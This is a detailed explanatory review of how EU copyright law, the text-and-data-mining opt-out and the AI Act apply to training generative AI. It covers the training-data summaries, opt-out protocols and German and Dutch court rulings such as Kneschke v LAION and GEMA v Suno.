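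Some outputs compete with authors without resembling any particular work. An image generator could produce so many cheap illustrations that commission prices fall by half, even if none of them copies an existing drawing. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* considers this kind of dilution in applying the three-step test to generative AI, and finds the test more constraining than most participants in the debate have acknowledged.

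The traditional reply is that copyright protects authors against copying, not competition. Nobody would stop a young illustrator from studying other people's drawings and charging less. But the illustrator does not need to copy millions of complete drawings into a dataset. Article 4 permits this copying, and the test covers the economic effects of what an exception permits.

The opt-out does little to prevent dilution. Guadamuz and his co-authors stress that a single work adds a negligible amount to a model. If that is right, an illustrator who removes her drawings from the training data would face almost the same competition as before, because the harm comes from the combined use of everyone's work. She would also struggle to show that copying her drawings in particular harmed her. Economists can estimate how much illustrators have lost, but deciding whether copyright should treat that loss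 as unreasonable harm or as ordinary competition requires a value judgment.

Hacker considers a narrow reading of Article 4 possible because generative training is more extensive than older kinds of mining and its output can compete with the works used for training. In the Verfassungsblog essay, he nonetheless prefers to address these concerns through a new compensation scheme. But payment would help only with the last part of the three-step test and would not resolve a conflict with the normal exploitation of the works.

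### What each answer means for payment

The table shows how the three main positions apply to the 800-word council article from earlier, assuming that a company trains in the EU and has lawful access to it.

| Position on Article 4 | Newspaper has not opted out | Newspaper has opted out |
|---|---|---|
| It covers training in full | Free | The company needs a licence or must leave the article out |
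| It covers analysis but not memorised copies | Free, unless the model memorises the article | The company needs a licence or must leave the article out |
| It does not cover generative training | The company needs a licence or must leave the article out | The same |

If Article 4 does not apply to generative AI, opting out becomes irrelevant, because a developer would need permission for every protected work in its dataset, including blog posts and holiday photographs by people who have never thought about licensing. Dornis and Stober conclude that the separate exemption for transient copies does not cover collecting and storing training data, so it would be of little use. Companies could also be liable for works they have already used without permission. Hacker predicts "very deep copyright trouble" for AI providers in this case.

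Authors would gain bargaining power, but many would still receive nothing. If an old article is worth one cent to a developer, and finding the owner and agreeing a contract costs €20, the developer will leave the article out. Large publishers and collective management organisations could avoid this problem by licensing thousands of works at once, so they would probably receive most of the money. An individual author's share would depend on contracts and distribution rules. Some developers would presumably train outside the EU, unless courts accepted that the model itself contains copies.

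If Article 4 does apply, only rightholders who have opted out can negotiate. Bonadio and colleagues warn that even then the author may not benefit directly, because the publisher or producer will usually grant the licence. Under the middle position, an author whose work a model has memorised could claim against the developer without having opted out. This would help the writers of famous songs more than regional journalists, whose articles a model is less likely to memorise.

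Dornis and Stober want fair compensation for creators whose work developers use, as do many of the scholars who reject their reading of Article 4. Quintais considers the present rules inadequate for paying authors and favours collective licensing and bargaining. The European Copyright Society wants the Commission to examine remuneration rights and other forms of compensation, while Bonadio and colleagues support paying authors through collective management or a statutory scheme. These scholars disagree with Dornis and Stober about whether authors already have a right to refuse the use of their work for training. If the Court of Justice decides that Article 4 covers training, authors who have not opted out will need new legislation to be paid for it.

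## 2024 to 2026: the AI Act's copyright duties and the opt-out in practice

An author who opts out of Article 4 still depends on developers to notice the opt-out and comply with it. In 2024, the EU required every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe to do so, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't. However, the EU has not yet settled how authors should opt out, and the largest developers disclose too little for most authors to find out whether their work was used to train a model.

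### What the AI Act requires

Article 53(1) of the EU AI Act contains two copyright duties. Under point (c), a provider must "put in place a policy to comply with Union law on copyright", and in particular to identify and comply with reservations of rights made under Article 4 of the CDSM Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Under point (d), the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* confirms that both duties also apply to companies that release free, open-source models.

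Neither point mentions payment.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Under Recital 108 of the AI Act, it monitors whether a provider has a policy and a summary, but does not check the training data work by work. If a developer ignores a regional newspaper's opt-out, the newspaper can report this as a sign that the policy isn't working. To get damages for its articles, it still has to sue in a national court.

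### Recital 106 and training outside the EU

Many leading developers are American and can train their models in the United States, where EU copyright law does not govern the copying. To keep this from giving them an advantage, Recital 106 of the AI Act states that any provider placing a model on the EU market should comply with the copyright duty "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" took place.

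However, this sentence appears only in a recital. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that Article 53 itself does not mention any effect outside the EU. The Court of Justice has long held that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from the article it introduces.

Defenders of recital 106 can answer that the AI Act regulates products rather than copying. The EU requires imported cars to meet European safety standards without claiming to govern factories in Japan. In the same way, it can require an American company to respect European opt-outs when training a model it wants to sell in Europe, while leaving the company free to ignore them when training models for other markets.

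Yet Article 53 requires a company to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and a company that copies an article only in Virginia does not break that law. An opt-out cancels an exception to European rights, and those rights do not apply in Virginia. On this reading, a policy could satisfy Article 53 while disregarding every European opt-out during training in the United States.

This second reading would give the duty little effect on many of the most widely used models, which is hard to reconcile with the specific reference to opt-outs. The wording of Article 53 is open enough for recital 106 to interpret it without contradicting it, so the Commission can probably enforce the duty against a company that trained abroad. But that would not make copying in Virginia an infringement of German copyright, and a German author could not use the recital to claim damages. Szpunar examines the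 separate question of whether EU copyright law itself can apply to foreign training in his opinion in *Like Company*.

### The Code of Practice, measure by measure

Article 53 does not explain what a good copyright policy looks like, so independent experts drew up a code of practice with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May. Communia's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) attributes the delay to pushback from several stakeholders. Fortune (2025) had reported in March that major copyright holders complained that the third draft "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to authors dealing with AI crawlers.

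The GPAI Code of Practice is voluntary. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the AI Act's requirements, but the Code states that following it "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". A signatory can therefore satisfy the AI Office and still lose an infringement case. The copyright chapter has five measures.

**Measure 1.1** requires a company to set out, in a single document, a copyright policy for all the general-purpose models it places on the EU market. The company must make someone responsible for carrying out the policy. The Code only encourages companies to publish a summary of it.

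Under **Measure 1.2**, which concerns lawful access, signatories promise not to bypass paywalls and other technical barriers when they crawl the web. They also promise to exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. This second promise does not cover a pirate library that no court or authority has yet recognised as such an infringer.

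**Measure 1.3** deals with opt-outs. Signatories must use crawlers that follow robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers what they may visit on a website. They must also respect other machine-readable protocols that either have been adopted by a European or international standards body or are state of the art, widely used by rightholders and "generally agreed" in discussions at EU level. They must publish information about their crawlers and let rightholders subscribe to updates.

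**Measure 1.4** requires companies to take proportionate technical steps to stop a model from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of use.

Measure 1.5 gives rightholders a contact point and a way to complain. Collective management organisations can complain for their members. The company must respond within a reasonable time but may dismiss manifestly unfounded complaints. The Code does not provide for compensation.

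OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the Code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In a comparison of published training summaries, Maynard notes that xAI says it has not signed the Code and that it honours opt-out signals directly. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act, and both xAI and Meta have since published summaries of their training data.

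### What the training summaries reveal

The European Commission published its template for these summaries on 24 July 2025 and called it a "common minimal baseline". The template covers six kinds of source: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, content the company crawled itself, user data, synthetic data made by other AI models, and other sources. Companies must also explain how they handled opt-outs and removed illegal content. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the template requires less detail about licensed data. Companies must publish the summary on their website, and wherever they distribute the model, by the time the model enters the EU market.

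For crawled content, the template asks for the names of the crawlers and a list of the top 10 percent of domains. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported soon afterwards that the scope of this list was unclear. Even a complete list would help some authors much more than others. If a developer crawled two million websites, it would name 200,000 of them, which might not include a small regional newspaper. A photographer would learn even less, because her pictures could appear on any of the sites. Open Future, a think tank whose proposals influenced the template, had proposed exact figures on the size and composition of datasets. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting broad ranges instead.

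Large developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty to do so began, Google released Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral released its third series of models in December. None of these releases came with a meaningful summary, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), although OpenAI and Google included very brief descriptions of the data in their technical documentation. Open-source developers were doing much better in early 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate*, an article in Tech Policy Press.

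The prospect of fines seems to have prompted providers to publish more summaries. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had found 39 by 7 August 2026 and 80 by December, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. AIAL's preliminary analysis identifies another 46 models that should have a summary but apparently don't, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6.

AIAL grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness, with a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed for this purpose. By December it had graded 64 of the 80. These are the results for some of the providers:

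| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |

The grades depend partly on what AIAL considers useful, and the group says it wants the summaries to help people enforce their rights. The omissions it describes are easier to check. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains. Most companies acknowledged using Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but did not say which version. Each version contains pages from a particular period, so a publisher who knew the version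 could look for its own articles. Some companies, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. Others wrote that they "may use" a filter, so it is unclear whether they did.

AIAL also had trouble finding the documents. OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

This problem also occurs outside the EU. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by a group at Stanford University, compares rules on disclosing AI data with nutrition labels and finds that such rules often miss their aims because policymakers pay too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. An author deciding whether to sue needs to know which of her works a company copied, when, and from where, but a summary with a tick beside "crawled data" includes none of these details.

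### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and ultimately restrict a model's access to the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

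The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and they also have to deal with cyberattacks and other dangers from advanced models.

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the Commission had contacted companies that had not published a summary or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. If a company does not respond, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to answer. The Office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers, according to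 Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Fines for copyright failures may take a while, as the procedure for imposing them was still a draft in October. The draft would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). In late November, the enforcement news in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) was about safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, not copyright.

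### How an opt-out works, and how it fails

The simplest way to opt out is to edit a website's robots.txt file. To keep out GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, a newspaper adds two lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler and the second closes the whole site to it. A compliant crawler reads the file before it fetches any pages, but the file cannot block a crawler that ignores it. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission, says that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt.

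Web engineers designed the file in the 1990s to manage traffic, so it identifies crawlers by name and does not distinguish between them by how they use a page. The newspaper has to know the name of each AI crawler and add new ones as they appear. Blocking all crawlers at once would also remove the newspaper from search engines. Missing crawler names in the training summaries are therefore a practical problem for publishers.

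Some companies use the same crawler for a search engine and for AI, so a newspaper that blocks it may also lose its place in search results. In 2023, Google introduced Google-Extended, a robots.txt instruction that lets publishers refuse the use of their pages for its Gemini models and still appear in its search results. When it was introduced, it did not cover AI-written answers in Google Search. The Code only encourages search companies to ensure that opting out of training does not directly harm a site's place in search results, so a signatory does not break a commitment if an opt-out causes such harm.

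Whoever runs a website controls its robots.txt file, but may not hold the rights to the content. A photographer who sells a picture to a hotel cannot edit the hotel's file. If another site republishes the newspaper's council article without permission, a crawler visiting that site will not find the newspaper's objection. Datasets made by others cause a similar problem. The Code's commitment to follow robots.txt covers crawlers that a signatory uses itself or has others use for it. It does not cover content that third parties collected independently, though the Code notes that copyright law still applies to that content.

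A crawler checks for an opt-out when it visits a site. If a newspaper opts out in 2026, a developer may still have articles it copied without objection in 2023. Article 4 lets the developer keep those copies for as long as mining requires, and the directive does not specify whether a later opt-out ends that permission. The Code requires companies only to explain how they respect reservations "at the time of crawling". Even if a developer deleted the files, its model would retain what it had already learned from them.

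Other opt-out methods try to solve some of these problems. An author can use a website's terms to explain exactly what she objects to, but software may misunderstand the statement. National courts have begun to decide when such a statement counts as machine-readable. Metadata, or information stored inside a file, can travel with a photograph from one website to another. A registry could store a digital fingerprint computed from the picture itself, so that software can recognise the picture even after someone has deleted its metadata.

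| Method | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | The website's operator | Names crawlers, not uses, and does not follow copies |
| Terms and conditions | The website's operator | Software may not understand them |
| TDMRep, a reservation attached to web pages or files | Mostly the website's operator | No formal standards body has adopted it |
| Metadata in the file (IPTC, C2PA) | Whoever creates or edits the file | Websites often strip it out |
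| Registry | Anyone whose claim the registry accepts | Someone must verify claims and developers must check every file |

A pilot called CommonsDB has tested a rights registry for works in the public domain or under open licences. Its organisers presented the results in September 2026 to an audience including AI developers and Commission officials, according to *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference* (McCarthy, 2026). Creative Commons wants the EU to build a registry for opt-outs as well.

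### The search for a common standard

The European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers EU trade marks, published *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* on 12 May 2025. The study found that rightholders were already using a variety of technical measures to opt out, with no single accepted system. It also discussed direct licensing by copyright holders, and the Council of the European Union has since quoted that discussion in a paper on the market for AI licences. Opting out and licensing are connected because a publisher has nothing to sell if developers can't detect its opt-out.

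The Commission used the EUIPO's findings as the starting point for a consultation in the winter of 2025–26. In the questionnaire, which Open Future (2026) published with its own response, the Commission announced a first list of machine-readable opt-out protocols. Signatories would have to respect the listed protocols, and the Commission would review the list at least every two years (CADE Project, *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*).

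The consultation considered seven opt-out protocols and found strong disagreement, according to CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*. CEPIC represents picture agencies, many of which have put rights information into image files for years. After a workshop on 2 June 2026, CEPIC urged the AI Office to accept this IPTC metadata alongside robots.txt and not as a secondary option for one industry. Disagreement at that workshop led the Commission to postpone the next one. Giuseppe Abbamonte, who heads the Commission's work on media policy, has described its talks with rightholders as "endless" and called the lack of a recognised opt-out protocol the "primary hurdle", Lexis+ reported.

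The AI Preferences group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a shared vocabulary for opt-outs. Two protocols can only work together if "no AI training" means the same thing in both. The group wants to define a few terms that websites could add to robots.txt, so that a newspaper could allow search and refuse training without listing every crawler. In December 2025, an editor of the group's draft wrote in *LAION Round 2*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, that the work had largely stalled. The draft had only two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and neither was close to consensus.

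Companies have introduced their own versions. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, offers three categories: training, input to an AI system (which includes retrieval) and search. Really Simple Licensing, developed mainly with American online publishers, adds broader categories and lets a website state a price. The blog post warns that such systems could make paid access to the open web normal and give a few intermediaries control over it. Paid access may appeal to a newspaper that wants to earn money from its content. But a price in a machine-readable file does not bind anyone who can lawfully copy the page without paying, so the newspaper still needs an effective opt-out.

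### Opt-out tools and the case for opt-in

AI companies accept robots.txt more readily than most alternatives. *Copyright & AI* (2026), published by the Disruptive Competition Project, a website run by the technology industry association CCIA, argues that none of the protocols under discussion is fit for purpose. It objects especially to TDMRep and to a system that attaches creators' statements to individual files, because anyone can alter metadata, websites routinely strip it out, and software cannot verify that the person who added it owns the work. It also argues that requiring several incompatible protocols would raise costs. The article favours leaving the task to standards bodies such as the IETF, and criticises the Commission for excluding technology trade associations from the workshops.

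The technical objections are serious. For instance, a false opt-out could keep a public-domain text out of training, and wanting rules for that before making a protocol compulsory is reasonable. But these objections do not show that robots.txt is enough, because it offers the hotel's photographer nothing. Waiting for the IETF also harms only rightsholders, since developers can go on collecting unmarked works while the engineers negotiate.

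Many rightholders want an opt-in instead, under which a developer would need permission before copying. Copyright normally works this way, and the Code acknowledges that exclusive rights depend on "prior consent" unless an exception applies. In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), the Court of Justice applied this rule to a French scheme for digitising out-of-print books, which allowed authors to object. The court found that France could not presume consent from an author's silence without ensuring that each author actually received notice. AI companies do not individually notify authors before copying their works from third-party websites.

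That judgment makes the poet's complaint harder to dismiss. An opt-out is supposed to preserve her choice, and she can't exercise a choice she doesn't know about or has no technical means to express. But the judgment does not make Article 4 unlawful, because France had acted without an EU exception for its scheme, whereas EU legislators created Article 4 as an exception.

Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, defends the opt-out as a compromise that spares developers from seeking a licence for every piece of content and still leaves rightholders some control. He argues that countries with restrictive rules may end up without AI models suited to their own languages and cultures. He acknowledges that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners and that no rule can maximise both. He points out that copyright would still protect authors against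 infringing outputs, but this protection would not prevent non-infringing outputs from diluting the market for their work.

Biga also accepts that an opt-out needs standardised, machine-readable reservations to work, so much of his case depends on standards the EU does not yet have. If the Commission could agree a list that covered copies on other people's websites, the opt-out would give rightholders much of the control they hope to gain from an opt-in, although they would still have to know about the opt-out and use it.

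### What developers have reason to do

The AI Act gives large companies a good reason to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, since both cost little compared with a fine of up to 3% of turnover. It gives them much less reason to make the summary precise. A precise list of websites would let a newspaper that had opted out see that it might have a claim, and a vague list might be enough to satisfy the AI Office. Until the Office rejects some vague summaries, lawyers for companies facing copyright lawsuits will probably advise them to reveal as little as possible.

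Other developers have an incentive to disclose, which probably helps to explain the grades. The Swiss AI Initiative relied on public datasets for its Apertus model and did not run its own crawler. Bria, whose summaries also got high grades, trained an image generator entirely on commercially licensed pictures, so disclosure is good advertising for the company.

Compliance is easiest when a single signal covers many works. A developer that wants 500 million images from five million websites has to read five million small files to follow robots.txt. Following metadata or a registry requires examining every image, and a registry also requires computing 500 million fingerprints and looking them up. Google could do this work more easily than a start-up. A free, shared checking service would reduce that advantage and weaken the argument that individual opt-outs are impractical.

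Because of gaps in the rules, an AI company that expects more websites to opt out has reason to crawl now and keep what it finds. If it uses an archive someone else collected, some of the Code's commitments no longer apply, but copyright law still does. If regulators accepted the narrow reading of recital 106, the company could ignore European opt-outs altogether by training in Virginia. Under the broader reading, it would have to respect the opt-outs wherever it trained, or keep the model out of Europe.

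When a developer does find a valid opt-out from a regional newspaper, it can exclude the paper with a line of code, probably with no noticeable effect on the model. A licence would require negotiations, a contract and a fee. The developer is therefore likely to exclude the newspaper unless the paper has something that is hard to get elsewhere, or joins enough other publishers that losing all of them would matter.

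## 2024 to 2026: what national courts have decided

The best-known EU rulings on AI training come from Germany. In Hamburg, a photographer lost twice to an association that had copied his photo to build a training dataset. In Munich, the music collecting society GEMA won against OpenAI and later against Suno, an American music generator, because their models could reproduce its members' songs. Appeals could still change the outcome of all three cases, and no court has yet decided how much training on a song or photograph should cost.

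### Kneschke v LAION: copying a photograph to build a dataset

LAION, a German non-profit association, publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, which developers can use to train image generators. Each entry contains a link to a picture and a description, but not the picture itself. LAION still had to copy the pictures to make the dataset. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated notice from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, LAION took an existing American list of image links and descriptions, downloaded each image, and used software to check whether the description fitted. If it did, LAION added the link and description to its own dataset.

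In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued for an injunction. According to the extract from the first judgment published in Dalloz Actualité (2024), he argued that such copying fails the three-step test because it allows authors to be replaced in many cases, or at least makes their work much harder to sell against free competition.

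The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim against LAION on 27 September 2024. According to *Kneschke/LAION* (2025), a Dutch case note, the court relied on the German version of Article 3, the exception for research organisations, and found that LAION's copying passed the three-step test.

The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), LAION could also rely on Article 4, a point the first court had left open. The judges reasoned that the download served mining because checking whether a picture matches its description produces information. They therefore did not need to decide whether the later training of a generative model is mining too. But they refused to exclude AI training purposes from the exception, because they thought legislators had wanted to enable machine learning (Hogan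 Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*).

The appeal court also treated building the dataset as applied research. Commercial developers can use the dataset, but the court did not see this as an obstacle because no private company had a decisive influence over LAION. The ruling is bad for photographers, who cannot opt out of Article 3. However, the dataset contains only links, so a company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them itself. It would presumably need its own exception for those copies and could not rely on LAION's status as a research organisation.

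### When is a sentence machine-readable?

The agency had objected to bots in an ordinary sentence on its website. The law firm Bristows' article *GEMA v Suno* (2026) notes that the first court, in 2024, took a broad view of what counts as machine-readable. The court's remarks on this were not binding because it had already decided the case under the research exception.

The appeal court accepted that the agency's objection counted as Kneschke's own, since he had used the agency to sell his pictures, but it was stricter about the form of the objection. It required a form that machines could understand, and Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could understand this one. Hogan Lovells points out that the sentence did not mention text and data mining. The court thought the technology of the time could not have worked out that a ban on bots, scraping and indexing also ruled out mining.

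This reasoning depends on when the copying took place. Today's language models can easily interpret such a sentence, so an objection that failed for copying done in 2021 might succeed against a crawler in 2026. Developers could reply that a crawler visiting millions of websites would still have to find the right page on each one and pay for a model to read it. Until a higher court settles the point, a newspaper would be wise to mention text and data mining expressly in its terms and also use robots.txt.

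The Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, *Datensatz für KI-Training*, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so LAION needs an exception. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining. The German statute helps LAION because it defines mining as the automated analysis of "one or more" works.

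Koch said the court would have to refer any open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Preiss expected a referral in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026), while AFP reported that the matter was open. According to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), the German court will announce its decision on 17 December 2026. If it refers the case, Kneschke will probably wait more than a year longer for a final answer.

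### DPG Media v HowardsHome: naming too few crawlers

The Amsterdam District Court ruled on robots.txt opt-outs in *DPG Media v HowardsHome* in October 2024. HowardsHome collected articles from publishers' websites to monitor the news for its clients. DPG Media and other publishers had robots.txt files that blocked only certain named AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. The court did not accept this as a reservation of rights against HowardsHome, so the company could rely on the Dutch implementation of Article 4.

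Kneschke's agency had objected to every bot, but in the wrong form. Any crawler could read the Dutch publishers' objection, which named too few of them. Having to list crawlers by name is therefore both a nuisance and a legal risk for a newspaper, because a company missing from the list may be free to copy its articles.

### GEMA v OpenAI: song lyrics inside a model

GEMA represents more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany. It sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT had reproduced, and the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favour in November 2025.

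The main question was whether the lyrics were in the model itself as well as in its answers. The judges compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's output and, according to PwC's *LG München*, ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. They concluded that the model's weights contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and that the model was therefore a copy of them under copyright law.

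The court also considered the probabilities the model had given to the tokens of the memorised lyrics, which were often close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. This is good evidence of memorisation, because a model that had only learned how pop songs generally go would be unlikely to give such high probabilities to every word of a particular one. Reproducing a long passage also requires very high probabilities, because a language model writes one token at a time and its chance of producing the whole passage is the product of its chances of getting each token right. For a 200-token lyric, a probability of 0.99 for each correct token gives about a 13% chance of producing the complete lyric (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), while a probability of 0.9 gives a chance of less than one in a billion.

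OpenAI argued that Article 4 covered the memorised lyrics. The court disagreed because lyrics that remain in a finished model are not used for further analysis. According to Mondaq, the judges distinguished the case from the first LAION ruling.

In the same month, the High Court of England and Wales reached a different conclusion about another model. It found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images in its weights, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. Both courts could be right about the facts before them, since one model may memorise a famous lyric while another retains no recognisable trace of a particular photograph.

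The Munich court ordered OpenAI to pay 80% of the costs of the case and allowed GEMA to publish the operative part of the judgment in a national newspaper at OpenAI's expense (LG München I, 2025). OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. The European Audiovisual Observatory points out that the ruling covers only the nine lyrics, so it does not oblige OpenAI to take a licence for GEMA's whole catalogue.

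### GEMA v Suno: six songs and 338 prompts

GEMA's second case, which the same chamber decided on 31 July 2026, concerned music rather than lyrics. GEMA sued Suno, which generates songs from a short description and, optionally, lyrics. The case covered five songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5".

According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Suno copied recordings from YouTube by stream-ripping, which turns a stream into a permanent file. It had to get around YouTube's "rolling cipher", which hides the address of each media file and frequently changes how that address is generated. Suno then trained its models in the United States on millions of complete recordings, including the six works.

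To gather evidence, GEMA's staff and lawyers prompted Suno with the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, such as "Schlager" (German pop), but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the prompt for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" 176 times and the one for "Big in Japan" 124 times. The other four works took between 4 and 14 attempts each, for a total of 338 prompts. Suno returns two recordings per prompt, and GEMA acknowledged selecting those that showed the infringement most strikingly, but said that the others infringed too.

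Suno replied that GEMA had provoked the results and that its model's weights contained only general musical patterns. It also argued that nobody could play a song from the weights, because no "parameter player" exists. The judges listened to the originals and the generated recordings in court and, PPC Land reports, compared the music without an outside expert. They found that a listener could still recognise the original despite changes such as a minor sixth in place of a major sixth. They likened a model that keeps a song as probabilities to an MP3 file, which also discards part of the sound.

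Suno stores its models on servers in Germany to give German users faster results, so the court found that copies of the songs existed there. It held Suno, not its users, responsible for the recordings, because the prompts were simple and did not specify the music.

The court rejected GEMA's claim against Suno under the German right of making works available online because of the number of prompts needed. That right requires that people can access a work at a time of their choosing, and someone who may have to try 176 times cannot do that. But GEMA succeeded under the broader right of communication to the public.

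### Why the mining exception did not help Suno

The court gave two reasons for rejecting Suno's defence under the German version of Article 4. First, as it had held in *GEMA v OpenAI*, keeping a song in a finished model serves no further analysis. Second, Suno did not have lawful access to the recordings, because it had bypassed the rolling cipher. The judges also found that YouTube had reserved rights in its content against crawlers, including in its robots.txt file. Suno had objected that YouTube held only non-exclusive licences to the songs and so could not reserve rights in them.

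Suno also argued that under the AI Act, a provider that publishes a training summary has done everything copyright requires and needs no licence. According to Bristows, the judges rejected this because they understood the Act as helping rightholders enforce copyright, not replacing it.

One passage of the judgment could affect many other developers. The court reasoned that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Taken literally, this would make unlicensed training on protected works unlawful in Germany whenever some memorisation is unavoidable, even if almost none of the works end up in the model. But the judges said elsewhere that not all models memorise their training data. They also did not need such a broad rule to decide the case, since Suno had trained in the United States and German law applied only to what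 happened in Germany.

### A German court applies American law

Because copyright is territorial, the Munich court applied American law to Suno's training in the United States.

The court first had to establish that it had jurisdiction. German law lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer before a single court, even if the infringements took place in different districts. The rule dates from the 1960s, when legislators gave the example of an event organiser who travels from town to town and keeps infringing. The court held that the rule also applies when some of the infringements take place abroad. Applying it to a data centre in America extends it considerably, and Suno would have good reason to challenge this on appeal. The judges considered the result reasonable because the rule is open only to collecting societies, which the law regulates closely, and not to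 authors or publishers suing alone.

The court then applied the four factors that American judges use to decide whether copying is fair use:

| Factor | The Munich court's finding |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Not transformative, because the model produces copies of the songs it trained on |
| Nature of the work | Highly creative, and Suno used the songs for that creativity |
| Amount used | Complete recordings |
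| Effect on the market | The generated songs can replace the originals |

American judges had ruled that training was fair use in cases against Anthropic and Meta. The Munich court said both cases differed from its own because the claimants in those cases had not shown that the models produced close copies of their books.

The court's treatment of the market is less convincing. Suno had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024, and the judges thought the effect would be obvious even if only one prompt in 176 produced a similar song. But the one-in-176 rate comes from people who typed in the lyrics of a particular hit and repeated the prompt until they got a close match. To estimate lost sales, one would need to know how many ordinary users do the same. GEMA cited online posts as evidence that users regularly enter original lyrics, but the posts do not show how often users listen to the result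 instead of the original song.

The court ordered Suno to stop copying the songs for training in the United States and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order may be difficult to enforce there because, as the judges noted, a state can enforce judgments only on its own territory unless the other state agrees. Whether Suno obeys may therefore depend on how much it wants to keep doing business in Germany.

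### Do Hamburg and Munich disagree?

The outcomes are compatible because the courts judged different copies. LAION downloaded a preview image, compared it with a text and left the image out of its dataset, whereas users could get recognisable songs from OpenAI's and Suno's models. Article 4 permits copies for analysis but not every later use of the material.

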